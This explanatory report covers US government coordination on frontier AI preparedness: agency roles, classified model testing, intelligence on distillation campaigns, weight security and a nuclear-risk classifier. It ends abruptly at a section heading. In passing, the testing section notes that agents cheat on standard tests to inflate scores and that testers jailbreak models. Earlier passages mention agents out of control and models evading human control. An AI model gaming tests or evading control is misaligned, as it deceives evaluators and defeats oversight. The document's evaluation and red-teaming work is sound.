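# Civil-military coordination in preparing for transformative AI

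## What AI preparedness is and which government bodies it involves

AI preparedness is the work of foreseeing, testing for, preventing and responding to serious harm from artificial intelligence. It involves both security bodies and civilian bodies. Security bodies are defence ministries, armed forces and intelligence agencies. Civilian bodies are government bodies outside defence and intelligence, such as standards institutes, regulators and emergency managers. Civil-military coordination is the joint work of the two, and it matters because knowledge of a threat and the authority to act on it often belong to different bodies. For example, an intelligence agency may know how a hostile state breaks into power grids but have no authority over power companies. The electricity regulator can give those companies orders, but may have no staff legally allowed to read the intelligence.

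### The basic terms

Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change the economy, security and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has used the term since 2016 to define what it funds. Muehlhauser explains in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who read the definition imagine a much smaller change. He charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history, and they changed more after the industrial revolution than after the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. In 2016 Open Philanthropy estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that such AI would arrive by 2036.

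A definition based on effects is of little use to officials who must act before those effects occur, so governments base their definitions on things they can measure earlier. Most of these definitions concern frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Frontier models are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military or otherwise dangerous uses. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, compares them with sensors, lasers and avionics, whose export many states control under the Wassenaar Arrangement.

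President Biden gave the idea a legal definition in his October 2023 order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), a wide range of uses, and strong performance at seriously dangerous tasks, or the potential for it after easy changes. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful hacking, and evading human control. A model counted even if its maker had added safeguards. In the interim, the order required reporting for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Anyone with the training records can check such a number. President Trump's Executive Order 14409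 instead defines a covered frontier model as one whose hacking ability passes a secret threshold.

### Six tasks

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses "preparedness" narrowly, to mean a government's ability to detect and prepare for urgent national security threats from AI. The broader sense also includes slower work, such as building up expert staff and writing standards.

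Governments usually prepare for risks by ranking them by likelihood and impact. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that this method suits AI poorly because expert forecasts differ enormously. They cite the British risk register, where an influenza pandemic ranked highest from 2008 to 2020. The resulting plans did not account for a disease spread by people without symptoms, as COVID-19 was. They propose that governments decide well before a crisis who will act, and with what authority, resources and expertise.

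AI preparedness consists of six tasks. To see how they connect, suppose a company is training a model that can find and exploit flaws in the software that runs power stations.

- Warning: somebody in government has to notice that such an ability is close, whether at an American company or in a rival state's laboratory.
- Testing: specialists run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do.
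- Release decisions: someone settles whether the company should make the model available, when, and to whom.
- Alerts to critical sectors: power companies, banks and hospitals need word of the flaws in time to repair them.
- Purchasing: the armed forces will want the same model for their own work, which makes the defence ministry a customer of the company it may also have to restrain.
- Emergency response: if an attack comes anyway, somebody has to take charge.

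Effort so far has gone mostly into testing and conditions for release. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, attributes this to incentives. Everyone gains a little from a well-rehearsed response, but the burden falls on the few who must slow down or keep spare capacity, so each waits for the others.

### Why the question has become practical

The best models of late 2026 can find and exploit software flaws with little human help, and many are now deployed as agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. IFP, a Washington think tank, saw a significant jump in the spring, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 proved much better than earlier models at running large-scale cyberattacks autonomously. Developers have released stronger models since. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a November Associated Press report published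 by ABC News, described mounting accounts of agents out of control. Private companies build these systems. The Defense Department and other agencies funded a large share of AI research in the twentieth century, but companies have driven much of the progress of the last decade, according to AIP, the American Institute of Physics. Officials who develop a technology themselves can write security requirements into it from the start, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that they have lost this advantage with AI. Companies, in turn, lack much of what governments know about weapons, hacking and foreign programmes, because it is classified.

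### Who does the work

The US has repeatedly changed how it divides this work among government bodies since 2023. Under the 2023 executive order, the Commerce Department collected safety reports from developers, and agencies with authority over critical infrastructure had to assess AI risks every year. Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, then made Commerce's AI Safety Institute the main contact for companies and divided testing among agencies. Trump rescinded the 2023 order on 20 January 2025. In June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Three days later he replaced NSM-25 with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is not addressed to Commerce. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026)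 interprets the replacement as a shift from cautious governance to fast adoption.

The table sets out the main bodies as they stand in late 2026.

| Body | What it knows | What it may lawfully do | What it lacks | Nearest UK equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department | Foreign communications, hacking methods, software weaknesses | Collect foreign intelligence; protect secret government networks; decide which models pass the hacking threshold | A general power to stop a company's release; an outside check on its judgements | GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency |
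| Defense Department (also Department of War since September 2025) | Military needs, weapons, opposing forces | Buy and use AI; set contract terms; defend its own networks | General authority over civilian industry; frontier models of its own | Ministry of Defence |
| National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department | Nuclear weapons design | Test models for nuclear and radiological dangers, using classified data | Authority over release | Atomic Weapons Establishment |
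| CAISSI, part of the Commerce Department | Testing methods; the models that companies share with it | Test models with their makers' consent; write voluntary guidance | Power to compel; money; a permanent director | AI Security Institute |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Homeland Security Department | Weak points in civilian federal networks and critical infrastructure | Give binding directions to civilian federal agencies; advise private operators | Command over private operators; assured early access to models | National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ |
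| Treasury | How banks and payment systems depend on one another | Coordinate protection of the financial sector; run a clearinghouse for software flaws | A dedicated budget request for the clearinghouse | HM Treasury, with the Bank of England |
| Sectoral regulators, each supervising one industry | How banks, grids or medical devices work and fail | Inspect firms and set binding rules within their industry | AI specialists; often, staff who may see secrets | Prudential Regulation Authority (banks), Ofgem (energy), MHRA (medicines) |

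The gaps had consequences in the spring of 2026. According to IFP, after the release of Mythos and GPT-5.5, the White House hurriedly assembled a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, CISA, which is responsible for defending critical infrastructure, still had no access to Mythos.

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is the government's main civilian tester of AI. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and then CAISI until autumn 2026. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News. IFP counted $15 million in the spring, because it included part of a loan, and put the cost of the centre's assigned work at $84 million, less than the Defense Department spends in an hour. Representative Jay Obernolte,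 who sponsors a bill to write the centre into law, thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop. Money also limits whom the centre can hire. The top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington was about $195,000 in 2025, and IFP argues that senior researchers would need more.

The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 it gained and lost one within days, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute now fills in. It has stopped publishing its evaluations, so in June the Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to have publication resume, as his office announced in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Partners still publish some of their joint work with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October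 Scale AI released DualChem, a test to help agencies judge the chemistry risks of AI models.

### Secrets, clearances and the power to decide

Governments classify information when its disclosure could damage national security. The United States has three main levels, in ascending order of expected damage: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. A separate law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, covers nuclear weapons design as "restricted data". A security clearance is official permission to see classified information, normally granted after a background investigation. Someone with a clearance also needs a work reason to see a particular document, and must read it in an approved place on approved equipment.

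An engineer who built an AI model may not be allowed to see the classified test questions that revealed its danger. The model itself has to be moved to a secure facility for testing, and in NSM-25 Biden told the Energy Department to work out the technical and legal means for such transfers. Agencies can share good security practice more easily. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that they can do so even when sharing the underlying intelligence would expose who supplied it or how an agency obtained it. Companies also keep much of what they know about their models from both competitors and officials.

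Disputes about who "leads" on AI often confuse advising, testing and deciding. Advisers give opinions that others may ignore, testers produce measurements, and deciders have legal authority to bind somebody. Under NSM-25, the AI Safety Institute ran unclassified tests for hacking, biological and chemical dangers, the NSA was to build classified tests of hacking, and the Energy Department led on nuclear risk. The institute passed worrying findings and recommendations to the developer. All the tests were voluntary, and the memorandum gave none of these agencies the power to stop a release. Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA's director one narrow decision, which models count as covered, and disclaims any licensing requirement. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the administration has also made Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced hacking ability, so some part of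 the government clearly has the power to bind a company.

### Five recurring problems

Joint work between civilian and security bodies tends to go wrong in the same few ways:

- Secrecy keeps findings and rules from people who need them, as when the White House finished its framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 and left it unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).
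- An unclear lead lets several offices claim the same decision, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes senior officials jostling over AI testing policy in this way.
- Conflicting missions set agencies at odds over the same fact, since an intelligence service may want to exploit a software flaw that a civilian agency wants everyone to repair.
- Unequal money and staff leave the civilian partner unable to check what the security partner tells it.
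- Distrust makes people hold back, whether they are companies wary of probing questions about a model's design and training or critics who fear that political pressure will alter or mute test results.

### How large a role for security bodies?

The argument for giving security bodies a large role is that they already have secret knowledge of weapons and foreign programmes, cleared staff, secure buildings and money. CSET also points to the danger that models will be stolen. Protecting a widely used model from a hostile state's hackers could take years, and few organisations have more experience of such hackers than the NSA. People who know how attacks work may also spot a danger if they can examine a model before its public release.

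Opponents object to the concentration of power and the secrecy that comes with it. The NSA both sets the hacking threshold and judges models against it, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns that no outside expert can catch its mistakes. Civil-liberties groups worry about what security bodies will do with AI themselves. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. Although CSET is interested in the NSA's help, it warns that too much government secrecy could breed mistrust abroad and prevent the public from responding to what the models can do.

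## What intelligence agencies can see, and how they help protect AI companies

The US government depends on its intelligence agencies for warnings about progress at foreign AI laboratories. The agencies also watch for foreign spies who try to steal from American AI companies, and Presidents Biden and Trump both told them to help those companies protect themselves. The agencies know much less about what the American companies are building, so civilian bodies and the companies themselves have to supply that information.

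### From secret report to public warning

Intelligence agencies start by collecting raw material. The NSA intercepts foreign communications, the CIA recruits informants, and satellites photograph construction sites. For AI, useful evidence might include chip orders, a new data centre's power supply or messages between researchers. Analysts then compare this material with public sources, such as research papers and models that anyone can download, and state how confident they are in their conclusions.

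The finished report is usually classified to protect the agency's sources and methods. To reach more people, officials can write a version known as a tear line, which omits the sources and methods and has a lower classification. Some people at a company may be able to read the tear line but not the original. If officials declassify the information, they can publish it.

The agencies went as far as publishing a warning about distillation, which means training one AI model on the answers of a better one. Developers often use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, but a rival can use it to copy a model's abilities without breaking into the developer's systems. Early in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this on a wide scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal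 AI secrets* (2026). In April Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, made a similar accusation in a White House memo. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* reported that he promised to alert American companies to such threats and help them coordinate their defences. Writers at Lawfare, a national security law publication, were "underwhelmed" by the promised measures.

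On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA published a joint advisory that named those three firms along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. MeriTalk reported that the six had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The targets included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies also said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

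The advisory was hardly an early warning for the companies under attack, which could already count suspicious queries in their own records, although they would have struggled to find out what officials in Beijing knew. It was more useful to the rest of the industry because it explained how to detect and block the campaigns. Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* reports that the advisory also encouraged cloud providers and other intermediaries to join the defence.

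### Why the agencies know less about American laboratories

US law protects Americans from US intelligence agencies much more than it protects foreigners abroad. The NSA may collect the communications of foreigners overseas for intelligence purposes without a separate warrant for each person. To target an American, or a company incorporated in the United States, the government must generally persuade a special court that the target is an agent of a foreign power. Congress set up this court in 1978, after investigators found that the agencies had spied on civil-rights and anti-war activists. Building a dangerous AI model does not make a company a foreign agent, so the NSA might be able to read a Chinese laboratory's internal messages about its next model but learn about an American company's model only when the company announces it.

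The government has two lawful ways to learn more about American models. Companies can volunteer information, and agencies can ask for access. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI (now CAISSI), has voluntary agreements with the leading developers, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*. The NSA holds its own talks, and its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) notes that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy on government computers, or testing it for security. All of these depend on the company's cooperation.

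In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026).

Companies also hold evidence about foreign attackers that the agencies lack. Suppose a user asks a chatbot several worrying questions about altering a virus. The company can see the questions but may not know who is asking. An intelligence agency may know that a group is looking for a biological weapon, but not that its members are using the chatbot. Neither has enough evidence to recognise the threat until they share what they know.

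### What NSPM-11 orders

Two parts of NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June 2026, deal with this work. In section 4(e), Trump told the director of national intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, to prioritise collecting and analysing information about foreign AI. This includes information about models, chips and data centres, and about foreign governments' AI policies where these threaten American security or competitiveness. The secretary of state must plan how to share the findings with allies.

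Biden's 2024 memorandum made rivals' operations against the American AI industry a top intelligence priority and directed agencies to give developers timely information about hackers and spies, according to GovCIO Media's *New White House Memo Directs National Security Agencies on AI*. Trump's order focuses more on what rivals are building.

Section 4(c) is about protecting American companies. It gave the Defense and Energy Departments, the director of national intelligence and the NSA until 3 October 2026 to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. These partnerships may include:

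- sharing intelligence about threats
- joint exercises in which friendly testers attack an AI system to find its weaknesses
- help with vetting staff
- security research that companies could not do alone
- better physical and computer security at data centres.

Companies can refuse, and the agencies do not have to offer everything on the list. Section 4(c) is separate from the memorandum's contract rules, under which firms that restrict how agencies use their AI could lose government business.

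The NSA must do its share through its AI Security Center, which is older than the memorandum. The agency set it up in 2023 after an internal study identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security challenge, SecurityWeek reported. A year later, the centre planned to work closely with a few large developers and tell them what it knew about state hackers, according to The Washington Times (2024). The defence authorisation act for 2026, the annual law that sets defence policy, then required the centre to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from hostile states, as Lawfare explains.

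### What has happened since June

On 8 December 2026, the NSA said that it was collaborating with AI companies because foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting their models, research, and people". *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026) and *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms to defend against foreign spies* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026) do not name a partner company or describe any particular help. The agency was responding to reports that it had pressed companies to pause research on code-breaking, but it did not say whether it had asked for a pause (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). The statement is good evidence that partnerships exist, but not that they have made any company harder to steal from.

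Trump has given the intelligence community a larger role in AI policy as a whole. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new federal task force that he calls the "Super Intelligence Force". It will coordinate the government's work on AI and consult AI companies, infrastructure operators and public interest groups. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton...* (2026) lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office among the task force's members. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, noted that CISA, the civilian agency that works with infrastructure operators every day, had no visible part in it.

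### How hard the models are to steal

A spy's main target is a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it, and can remove its safeguards. Unreleased models may be especially attractive. The Cipher Brief warns that China could use stolen ones to improve its military and its hacking of American infrastructure. Outsiders cannot query an unreleased model, so they cannot distil it by training another model on its answers. They would have to steal it or the research behind it.

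The research organisation RAND proposed a five-level scale for this problem in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level describes the attackers that a company should be able to stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers |
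| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND counted 38 ways to steal the weights, including bribery, undiscovered software flaws and physical break-ins. It advised keeping fewer copies, giving fewer people access to them and making it hard to move large amounts of data out. Reaching the fifth security level would take years of work and probably government help.

Companies reveal little about where they stand on this scale. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said the new measures should stop criminal hackers, but it did not promise that they would stop a state that specifically targeted it. That would have put it at around the third level. It may have improved since, but outsiders have little evidence because, as VandeHei observes, the companies secure and police themselves.

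Intelligence matters most at the top two levels. A company can install better locks without help from the NSA, but it is much less likely to discover on its own that a foreign service is interested in one of its engineers or has found a flaw in a supplier's equipment.

### The proposed AI Threat Fusion Center

Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon agency that counters weapons of mass destruction, argues in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026) that the government needs a permanent organisation for exchanging this kind of information. She calls the government's handling of Anthropic's Mythos model a "pickup game", in which officials and companies made up the rules as they went along. In her proposed AI Threat Fusion Center, which has not been set up, government and company staff with security clearances would combine intelligence with what companies learn from their models.

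The centre would focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and Hersman would start with biology. Governments and companies already have ways to share information about cyberattacks because these are common. They have no such channels for biological attacks, which are rare, and much of what governments know about the people who might attempt one is highly classified.

In the case of the suspicious chatbot user, the company would send the centre the relevant questions and answers, but not identifiable user logs or trade secrets. Analysts would compare the exchange with secret reports about groups seeking weapons. They could then use a tear line to tell the company what else to look for, and warn other agencies if the danger seemed urgent.

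The law makes it harder for companies to share information. A company that passes on findings about weapons may break export-control rules, so saying nothing can be safer. Rivals that pool information also risk breaking competition law. Hersman suggests legal protection for companies that share in good faith, and she would have the centre combine anonymised data so that the companies do not exchange it directly. Security clearances are another obstacle, because they take a long time to get and are open only to US citizens. She therefore expects the centre to rely on a small core of cleared experts and to brief other people once, for a specific purpose.

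Hersman models her proposed centre on the National Counterterrorism Center, which combines information from several agencies under legal rules protecting Americans' data. The National Counterterrorism Center is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. If the new centre were too, it would answer to Clayton. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that Clayton's task force is studying how to use existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly. Hersman wants a strict barrier between the centre's data and any punishment of companies. That barrier would be harder to trust if Clayton oversaw both the centre and the task force.

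According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan suggested a civilian alternative, an information-sharing centre led by the Department of Homeland Security. Companies might trust it more, but it would probably handle less of the secret material that Hersman wants them to have. She sees existing centres of this type as partners, since they deal mainly with hacking incidents and software flaws.

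### The Five Eyes warning and the Pentagon's futures committee

Agencies can give some warnings publicly. On 22 June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned business leaders that frontier AI would transform cyber attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes*.

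The agencies recommended five steps, according to Infosecurity Magazine: disconnecting systems that do not need to be online, installing security updates faster, dealing with software that its makers no longer support, restricting access to sensitive systems and rehearsing the response to an attack. This is ordinary security advice, and the agencies themselves spoke of "getting the basics right". The urgency was new, and it carries some weight because the agencies have secret information. A company's security chief could use the statement to win a bigger budget, but would need more detail to know which systems to fix first.

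Armed forces need longer-range warnings because they plan years ahead. Section 1535 of the 2026 defence authorisation act ordered the secretary of defence to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, according to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*. The senior defence officials who are to sit on it must shape the department's strategy for advanced AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) adds that they are to study the military implications of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work.

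There is no clear public sign that the committee has met. In June 2026 an amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) proposed that the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer lead the department's preparations for artificial general intelligence, which suggests that at least some in Congress thought the work still needed a leader.

### Objections

Closer work with intelligence agencies could push foreign researchers out of American AI companies. These companies employ many people who are not US citizens and cannot get clearances. In December 2026, Reuters reported, according to The Straits Times, that the NSA was considering a clearance requirement for sensitive AI work on cryptography. If such a rule applied broadly, the companies would lose talent they could not easily replace.

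NSPM-11 is milder, since it only offers vetting help to companies that want it. Background checks also do not have to depend on citizenship. Companies could limit the strictest checks to the few people able to copy a model's weights, much as biology laboratories vet staff who handle the most dangerous germs. Some screening is clearly necessary, since Amazon has flagged nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives to get jobs, according to Nextgov.

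Companies also fear that information they share for protection will be used to regulate them. The NSA decides which models count as covered, and according to VandeHei, it also examines unreleased models, and occasionally delays them, more than the public knows. Users also have reason to worry, because the suspicious questions that interest the agencies come from private conversations. Sharing creates a security risk too. In November, Nextgov reported that hackers had broken into an unclassified intelligence system used by the CIA and the office of the director of national intelligence.

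The government has responded to some of these concerns. A new administration memo gives agencies 12 months to encourage companies to report cyber threats voluntarily, and eases the companies' legal liability for doing so (Stan, 2026, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat sharing*). NSPM-11 forbids agencies to use AI for unlawful surveillance, and Kosiba has said that people at the NSA will always check that the agency's use of AI complies with the law.

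Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, thinks this leaves open who decides what is lawful. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz both want Congress involved, and Nguyen wants it to write the surveillance ban into law. Hersman's barrier between shared data and punishment would also be more convincing as a law than as a promise, which the next president could withdraw.

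Another worry is that agencies exaggerate threats, since doing so can bring them money and influence and outsiders cannot inspect the evidence. The timing of the distillation warnings has added to this worry. Kratsios published his memo shortly before Trump was due to seek economic concessions in Beijing, according to Axios. Gizmodo noted that the September advisory came out in the same month as planned US-China talks on AI security. The Chinese embassy called the April accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

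In the agencies' favour, OpenAI and Anthropic had complained of distillation before the government did, and Google had described an attack on Gemini that involved 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare. These companies compete with the Chinese firms, so they are not neutral. Civilian testers can check claims about what foreign models can do more independently, and CAISI has already evaluated a DeepSeek model, according to Horizon. But a test cannot show what the Chinese government knew about how a model was made, so the public has to take the agencies' word on that.

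## Testing AI models with classified knowledge

Some tests of AI models work only if the testers know government secrets. In the United States, the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, has agreements with the leading AI companies, but the NSA and the Energy Department hold most of the relevant secrets. Civilian and security agencies have worked together on tests since 2024. In 2026 they also competed to lead the work, and the security agencies gained more influence over it than the civilian ones.

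### Why some tests need secrets

Suppose a tester asks a model how to overcome a particular obstacle in building a nuclear bomb, and the model gives a long, confident answer. A weapons designer can tell whether the answer would work, but a physicist without a security clearance, who may find it plausible, cannot, because the correct answer is classified.

A test's questions may be as sensitive as its answers. A good test focuses on the steps where most weapon builders would fail, so publishing it would show them what to work on. Publication would also make the test less accurate, because developers train models on text from the internet, and a model that has already seen the answers scores better than it should.

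A model can produce secret information without being given any. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design is generally restricted from the moment it exists, no matter who or what produces it. If a model worked out an accurate design on an ordinary office computer, the testers could have a security breach.

Hacking raises similar problems, since a realistic test might use a software flaw known to the NSA but not to the software's maker. Officials also want to know whether a model has picked up classified information and might reveal it. In *‘It feels like early COVID’*, Gold quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who thinks only the government can measure this properly.

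Most testing of AI models doesn't require classified information. CAISSI measures general ability with ordinary problems in programming, reasoning and mathematics, according to a March presentation by its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026). Classified tests are harder to staff, and outside scientists cannot check them for mistakes, so it makes sense to keep them for cases where a public test would be dangerous or useless.

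### How a classified test works

Testers first need access to the model. The version the public uses will refuse many dangerous requests, so testers learn little from it about what a thief could do with a stolen copy. Developers therefore often give CAISI models with weaker safeguards or none, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. They also waive their terms of service so testers can try to "jailbreak" a model, or trick it into ignoring its safeguards.

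Classified tests also require a secure facility. The NNSA, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency, began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

Specialists write the test questions. They might mix factual questions with faults to diagnose and long tasks for an AI agent. To test hacking skills, they can build a sealed copy of a company's network and see how far the model gets. They also need a comparison, such as the score of a graduate student with a search engine, because a high score may only mean that the questions were easy.

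Testers ask the model each question several times because its answers vary. Experts grade the written answers, while software can check whether an agent has reached a protected file. Someone should also read the records of what the agent did, because agents can cheat. NIST reports that CAISI has published research on how agents do this in standard tests to get higher scores.

Officials must also choose a threshold, the score at which a model counts as dangerous enough to require action. If the threshold on a test of 50 hacking tasks is 25, a model that completes 26 has crossed it, but with so few tasks, luck could easily have moved its score by as many as seven in either direction. Better tools or instructions might also have raised the score. Officials who set the threshold low will spend time on harmless models, but if they set it high, they may miss a dangerous model that scored poorly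 because testers gave it inadequate tools or instructions.

Finally, the testers decide what to tell the developer. If they report only that the model failed, its engineers will not know what to fix, but explaining exactly which answers were dangerous may give away the secret the test was meant to protect. The testers can brief the few employees with clearances, or write an unclassified summary, called a tear line, for the rest.

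### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic and the NNSA found a practical way to turn secret findings into a safeguard. After a year of testing Claude, NNSA staff listed signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff use it. Anthropic then built a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, and announced it in August 2025.

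To test the classifier, the partners needed conversations that they already knew to be harmful or harmless. Because Anthropic had to protect its users' data and the NNSA its secrets, Anthropic generated artificial prompts from examples the NNSA provided. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300. The NNSA checked the classifier's scores against the correct labels, Anthropic improved the classifier, and they repeated the process.

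The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct.

The absence of false alarms is limited evidence that the classifier rarely raises them. All the errors were missed harmful prompts, which made up 5.2 per cent of the harmful prompts and 3.8 per cent of all prompts, so about 73 per cent of the prompts must have been harmful (3.8 divided by 5.2). If there were 300 prompts in total, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.6 per cent of harmless prompts would still have about a one in 20 chance of flagging none of the 80.

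The classifier did raise false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a portion of real Claude conversations. It flagged some that were only about events in the Middle East, where nuclear weapons were in the news. Anthropic recognised these as false alarms by using a second tool that summarises several flagged conversations together for more context. Anthropic's announcement gives no false-alarm rate for real conversations. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. This is encouraging, but their prompts were deliberately alarming, and a careful weapon builder would be less obvious.

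### False alarms across a million conversations

Even a low false-alarm rate causes trouble when nearly all conversations are harmless. The numbers in this table are illustrative. Suppose 100 out of a million conversations are real attempts to get help with a nuclear weapon, and the classifier catches 95 of them.

| False-alarm rate (illustrative) | Harmless conversations flagged | Real attempts among flagged conversations |
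|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | About 1 in 2 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | About 1 in 12 |
| 1% | 10,000 | About 1 in 106 |
| 3.6% | 36,000 | About 1 in 380 |

If *p* is the share of conversations that are dangerous, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged conversations that are real attempts is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When *p* is tiny, this share depends mostly on *f*. In this example, raising the detection rate from 95 to 100 per cent would find five more attempts, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 to 0.1 per cent would spare reviewers 9,000 harmless conversations.

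With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, a reviewer who spent five minutes on each flagged conversation would need about 840 hours to read them all. A stranger would also be reading the private messages of thousands of harmless users. The actual false-alarm rate across all traffic is probably lower, since most people ask chatbots about things like homework and code, which a nuclear classifier should rarely flag. But real attempts may also be much rarer than 100 in a million. An intelligence agency that received such alerts from several companies would have the same difficulty on a larger scale.

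### TRAINS and the agreements with companies

No single agency has the expertise to test for every danger, so in November 2024 the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, set up a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). The institute chaired it, and the other members came from the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security (including CISA), and the National Institutes of Health. They agreed to work together to develop tests, assess risks and attack models in exercises. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

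The arrangement lets a small civilian office use expertise that it could not afford to hire. CAISI deals with the companies and organises the tests, while specialists from other agencies take part and give feedback. CAISI then passes the findings to agencies that can use them. The arrangement's weakness is that the members have no obligations to the chair. They set up TRAINS to carry out Biden's NSM-25, which Trump has rescinded, so TRAINS no longer has the backing of a presidential directive.

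The centre signed its first voluntary agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024. It kept testing models in Trump's second term, although many had expected early in the term that it would turn from safety to promoting AI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. By March 2026 its official aims included spreading American AI at home and abroad, tracking competition with China and protecting American AI from adversaries.

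On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already updated its existing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The new agreements let the government test models before and after release, including in classified settings. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The developers receive the results confidentially so they can improve their safeguards.

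### What section 3(a) of the executive order does

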